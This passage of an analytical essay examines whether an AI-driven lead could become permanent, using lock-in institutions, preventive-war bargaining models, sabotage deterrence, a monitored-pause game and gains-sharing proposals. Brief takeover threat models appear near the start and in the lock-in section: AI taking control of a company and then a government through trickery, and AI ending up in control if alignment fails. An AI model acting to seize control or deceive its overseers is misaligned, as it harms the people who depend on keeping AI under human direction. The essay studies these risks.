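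Christiano's doubts apply mostly to companies and other small actors. The same review quotes him as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress sped up. Kokotajlo answered that a small organisation can take control of a large one. He imagined a company taking over the United States government through lobbying, activism and trickery rather than war, perhaps after AI had taken over the company.

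Current leads are in the range they disagree about. AI developers are commonly four to seven months apart, but that gap would equal decades of progress at today's pace only if progress became far faster and the gap lasted through the acceleration.

### Could institutions make a lead permanent?

Dominant states have always lost their position eventually. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022, published online by Forethought in 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could change this. They claim that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They define lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

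Their first step concerns memory. Written laws leave later generations to guess what the people who wrote them would have wanted in new situations. An institution could instead store entire AI minds that understand its purpose and consult them about each new case. Keeping several copies protects them against random damage. If each of three copies of a digit has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 cases. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100,000. A fire or earthquake can damage many copies at once, so the institution would keep them in different places.

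The next step, which the authors are less certain about, is to keep the institution loyal to its goals. AI systems that learn from experience might slowly change their values, as people do. To prevent this, the institution could restart an unchanged copy of the original AI for every important decision, let many copies vote, or reset its systems regularly. At the extreme, it could forbid any line of thought that might change its values, including much of philosophy.

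Finally, the institution has to survive opposition. This argument assumes that it begins with uncontested economic and military dominance. It could then watch everyone closely enough to prevent them from building dangerous weapons, a rival power or an independent settlement in space. Foreign conquest ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world institution would have no foreign enemies. A ruler with loyal machines as soldiers wouldn't have to fear that they would join a rebellion.

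AI rulers also wouldn't die of old age, but it isn't clear how much difference that would make. The economist Bryan Caplan thought succession was by far the largest cause of ideological change in communist Russia and China. However, an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that dictators who didn't age would stay in power only about four years longer on average.

The argument is about feasibility. It starts where Davidson's ends, with an actor that already dominates or with most of the world's powers in agreement, so it gives no reason to think a leader will get that far. It also assumes that people will have learned to make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden and his co-authors think that if people don't learn this and keep building more powerful AI, AI may end up in control instead of the leader.

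Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his original discussion of it hand-wavy and notes that it had no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail but acknowledges that it can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

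Competition is another difficulty. An institution that forbids new ideas in order to preserve its values may grow more slowly than one that allows them. Slower growth wouldn't matter to a ruler with no rivals, but a leader with 60 per cent of world output might have to choose between protecting its values and protecting its lead. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that such a leader could increase its stability gradually, starting with enough to last a few decades.

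Shares of power could also become permanent without a single ruler taking over. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers a future in which defence is so much easier than attack that whoever first holds a star system can keep it indefinitely. The first division of space would then strongly influence every later one, even if the owners traded. This would preserve a leader's advantage, but it would equally protect any star systems a late starter got before they were all taken.

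## What do rivals do when they expect the gap to widen?

Countries that expect to fall far behind can attack early, form a coalition, sabotage the leader's projects, negotiate limits, or settle for a smaller share of a larger total. Growth models such as the one in Davidson's essay for Forethought leave out most of these choices. Declining states have usually responded without starting a war, but past shifts in power were much slower than those some forecasters expect from AI.

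### Why a declining state might attack first

Because war destroys things that both sides value, two rivals who agree about who would win should both prefer a peaceful division that reflects their strength. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the commitment problem as one reason such rivals sometimes fight anyway. A rising state can promise generous terms today, but nobody can hold it to them once it is strong enough to demand better ones. A declining state that foresees this may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

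A state that expects to fall behind a rival may go to war even if it never expects an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been worthless, because a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy there and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fear of a stronger Russia made Germany more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

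Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for when bargaining breaks down. The shift in power from one period to the next must be larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. In symbols:

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and the declining state could each secure by fighting, B is the value of everything they have to divide now and in future, and δ is the weight they give to the next period relative to this one. If both are very patient and war destroys a fraction d of the prize, the condition becomes:

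Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning in one period. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, the two sides fight when Δ is more than about 11 percentage points.

The difference in growth rates determines how fast power shifts. Suppose two states start equal, a period is one year, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined resources (the ratio form of the contest formula with m = 1). If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of the nine tenths that would survive the war. If it waits a year, it can keep only what the rising state couldn't then take by force.

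| Rising state's growth advantage | Its chance of winning a year later | What the declining state keeps if it waits | What it expects from fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 50.7% | 54% | 45% |
| 20 points | 55.0% | 51% | 45% |
| 67 points | 66.2% | 40% | 45% |

In this example, peace holds when one rival's growth rate is 3 percentage points higher than the other's, but not when it is 67 points higher. With continuous compounding, 67 points is roughly the difference between doubling every year and doubling every thirty years. The threshold is about 45 points, far above any difference between great powers so far.

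The table assumes that power shifts for only one year. Krainin (2015) found that slower shifts can also cause war if they persist, sometimes only after a delay. Suppose the 20-point advantage lasts seven years, and both states value each year 3 per cent less than the one before. The rising state's chance of winning would then reach 80 per cent. Even if the rising state gave its rival the whole prize for those seven years, peace would be worth about 42 per cent of the total to the rival, less than the 45 per cent it could expect from fighting at once. With a 3-point advantage, the same offer would make peace worth at least 55 per cent, however long the advantage lasted.

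The expected damage from war matters as much as the speed of the shift in power. If war would destroy more than a third of the prize, no shift between states that start equal is large enough to meet the simplified condition for preventive war. Nuclear weapons should therefore discourage such wars. But that calculation assumes that a later war would be just as destructive. If the leader would soon be able to disarm its rival while suffering little damage, the rival could expect to keep almost nothing by waiting, and might prefer even a terrible war now.

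### How often do shifts in power lead to war?

Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". He also reports the political scientist Jack Levy's view that preventive motives alone are rarely enough to cause a war.

The theory is hard to test because leaders act on how powerful they expect other states to be, and historians can't observe those expectations directly. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) uses a statistical model to forecast each state's future chance of winning a war. When a state's forecast improves, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it. This supports the commitment problem as an explanation for war, provided that leaders' expectations resembled the model's forecasts.

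Organski's power transition theory predicts that a major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the dominant state. In the few cases he and Kugler examined in *The War Ledger*, the strongest powers fought each other only when one was overtaking another, and then only about half the time.

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Kim and Morrow (1992) doubt that one state overtaking another explains the largest wars. If everyone can see a state rising, others should make concessions to it, so its grievances shouldn't build up. A state that expected a long and bloody war also wouldn't start one. They argue that big wars begin as small ones that grow when other powers join in, as the First World War did after Austria attacked Serbia. A shift in power may cause the small war without explaining why it spreads.

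Other studies examine why only some power shifts are dangerous. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) concludes that declining authoritarian states preferred preventive war but that no democracy had ever started one. Democracies have used preventive force on a smaller scale, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee 2006) compares twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and argues that military strategy decides the outcome. A declining state is likely to attack if it plans to win by rapid manoeuvre, but not if it expects to wear its opponent down. In Powell's terms, a quick victory would mean a low d.

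Most declining powers have cut their commitments instead. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in rank, and found that it retrenched in 11 to 15 of them. Around 1900, for instance, Britain accepted American dominance in the Caribbean and concentrated its navy closer to home.

The theory also has trouble explaining why weak but rising states go to war, since they would be stronger if they waited. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan did so in the Second World War. In 1941 Japan's main oil supplier, the United States, cut it off, and Japanese leaders chose to seize oil fields in south-east Asia before their reserves ran out. This suggests that a late starter may fight if it believes the leader can stop it from growing.

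### Coalitions against the leader

States can offset a rival's growth without a war by finding allies. Kim and Morrow note that declining powers tend to look for them, so a challenger may pass the leading state in its own resources well before it passes that state and its allies combined. Rivals of a fast-growing leader can also form alliances, but they may have little time. Suppose the leader produces 40 per cent of total output and three rivals produce 20 per cent each, which makes them 1.5 times as large as the leader together. If the leader grows 7 percentage points faster than they do, it overtakes all three combined in just under six years. If it grows 67 points faster, it does so in about seven months.

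Each rival also has reason to leave the work of resisting the leader to the others, or to make its own deal with the leader. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (William Wohlforth and colleagues, 2007) examines state systems well beyond modern Europe and finds that one power often came to dominate because its neighbours failed to cooperate.

A leader that grows rich through trade may provoke less resistance than one with a large army. Jack Levy and William Thompson studied five centuries of European alliances in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) and found that great powers often combined against the strongest land power, but seldom against the strongest sea power, which was usually also the leading trading economy. A sea power could take its rivals' colonies and trade but was less able to occupy their homelands. If AI gave a leader new weapons as well as wealth, its rivals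 might combine against it as they did against land powers.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival is close to using it to dominate, because letting the project finish would be too risky. The state might begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a model's training, and in the extreme bomb data centres. If every state knows this, the threat should deter them all from trying to race ahead. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and argue that it already describes the great powers' position.

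States could try to make the threat of sabotage less likely to lead to war. They could agree in advance which kinds of sabotage count as a limited response, build data centres far from cities and let one another verify what their AI projects are doing.

Powell's condition suggests why sabotage is tempting. If sabotage destroyed only 2 per cent of what was at stake, a shift in power of about 2 percentage points would be enough to justify it. Between equally powerful rivals, that shift would occur if one grew about 8 percentage points faster than the other. But in Powell's model fighting settles the dispute for good, whereas sabotage may only delay the other side by a few months.

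Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND criticise the nuclear analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack, while this proposal depends on attacking first to stop a technology from being developed. They also doubt that the attacks would work reliably, because the targeted state could spread its computing over many sites or protect it underground. That state might also retaliate.

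Another problem is knowing when to act. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the point at which AI begins to improve itself rapidly is too vague and may come too late to serve as a red line. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), adds that spies who watch chips and buildings could miss a breakthrough in methods or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance. A state that feared missing the moment might attack early, which would bring back the danger of preventive war.

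### Could rivals agree to pause?

Two countries could instead agree to stop advancing at the same time. The AI Futures Project has described such an agreement, called Plan A, in which the United States and China pause AI development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Gan uses a game to study how long such a pause could last before one side preferred to cheat or leave.

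In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other pauses, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whether the other pauses or advances, so both race.

Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat because a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme, leaving both with a payoff of 1.0. It would do so, since continuing to wait would give it only 0.6. If the chance of discovery in time is at least 32 per cent, cheating is worth no more than the 2.5 from cooperation. If the follower cheats, the leader has as long to respond as the follower would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The shorter that time, the more intensive the monitoring must be, and neither country will put more into monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation.

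Catch-up time falls during the pause even if both countries comply. Their AI capabilities stay frozen, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a secret programme that starts later can do more research each month. Gan contrasts this with the shifts Powell describes, because the visible gap between the countries doesn't change.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs | Value of racing |
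|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 | 1.0 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. Plan A's pause is meant to last about three times as long.

That date is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan assumed the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the risks of catastrophe. He also assumed that the follower starts with a catch-up time of 12 months, computing power doubles every six months, the follower always has 12 months to detect and answer a secret advance by the leader, and neither country needs time to restart.

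Changing these inputs moves the date a great deal:

- If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until at least month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, cooperation never starts.
- If a country needs two months to restart, cooperation ends in month 10.9. It ends in the same month if computing power doubles every three months instead of six.
- If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research, cooperation lasts until month 25.5, because it becomes safer and therefore more valuable.
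- If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and does all its own research, cooperation never starts at the original monitoring cost.

An agreement that also limited the growth of computing power would slow the fall in catch-up time. In his game, Gan also treats a temporary lead in AI as decisive. But in his calibration, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated would lose first place for a while and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The monitoring is only just enough to make cheating unattractive, and a country that cheated anyway would not be discovered in time in 68 per cent of cases.

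### Why a smaller share might be enough

Eric Drexler makes a more hopeful argument in his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018). The name combines "utopia" with "Pareto improvement", the economist's term for a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. He argues that if AI enormously increases total resources, actors whose wants can largely be met gain more by securing a share than by fighting for a larger one.

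If an actor's utility is logarithmic, every doubling of its resources is equally valuable. Moving from 50 to 90 per cent of a fixed total adds ln 1.8, or about 0.6, to its utility. Keeping 50 per cent while the total grows a thousandfold adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, nearly twelve times as much. Even if the actor's share fell from 50 to 10 per cent during that growth, its utility would rise by about 5.3.

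Growth discourages fighting because an actor that fights could lose the growth. It doesn't make the larger share less attractive. With logarithmic utility, moving from 50 to 90 per cent of the total adds 0.6 to an actor's utility, however large the total is. Suppose an actor can accept half of the larger total or fight for 90 per cent of it, and would be left with only its present resources if it lost. The table shows how likely victory must be for fighting to be the better choice.

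| Growth of the total | Chance of victory needed |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 54% |
| 10-fold | 80% |
| 1,000-fold | 92% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 96% |

If the loser could still expect a tenth of the larger total, the required chance would be 73 per cent in every row. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest when conflict could ruin everyone's prospects, or when wants have an upper limit, so that a larger share eventually adds almost nothing.

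A state with a tenth of a vastly larger total may be rich but unable to defend itself, and it could lose everything in a war. It may therefore want a larger share for protection rather than consumption. A secure deterrent would reduce its fear of attack.

Status doesn't grow with the total either, because only one country can be the most powerful. And for some values, more resources always matter. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may value the last star system as much as the first. For such a person, raising their share from 50 to 90 per cent after thousandfold growth is worth 400 times everything the world has today. In the table's example, that person would need a 56 per cent chance of victory to fight, instead of 92 per cent.

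### Sharing the gains in advance

Drexler's argument holds only if late starters believe they will receive their share. Under several proposals, the likely winners would promise it early. In his book on superintelligence, Bostrom suggested that an AI company could pledge to distribute any profits above a very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year, to all of humanity. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), which proposes that companies sign a binding commitment to give away part of their profits if these ever reach a substantial fraction of world output.

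Such a promise is cheap while success is unlikely. A company with a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $10 trillion could pledge a tenth of it at an expected cost of $1 billion. If it does earn the $10 trillion, keeping the promise will cost $1 trillion, and the company may by then be powerful enough to change the terms. OpenAI has already given up a milder commitment. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above that to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, which left the non-profit with a stake of about a quarter.

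Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI and offer the technology's benefits to a growing number of other countries in return for their support. The coalition would keep its military superiority, so the other countries would have to trust it to keep sharing them.

Fearon's analysis suggests giving rivals some of the sources of power, not just a promise of income. A rising state can gain from limiting its own strength if this prevents an attack. European powers once had a similar practice called compensation, in which they expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. In AI, the equivalent might be data centres that other countries host and could control, which would be harder to take back than a yearly payment.

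Handing over power is also risky, because the recipient may use it to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin wanted in order to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to demand more concessions. The refusal led to a war that Fearon thinks both sides wanted to avoid. A leader asked to share advanced chips with a rival would face the same choice between risking further demands and risking war.
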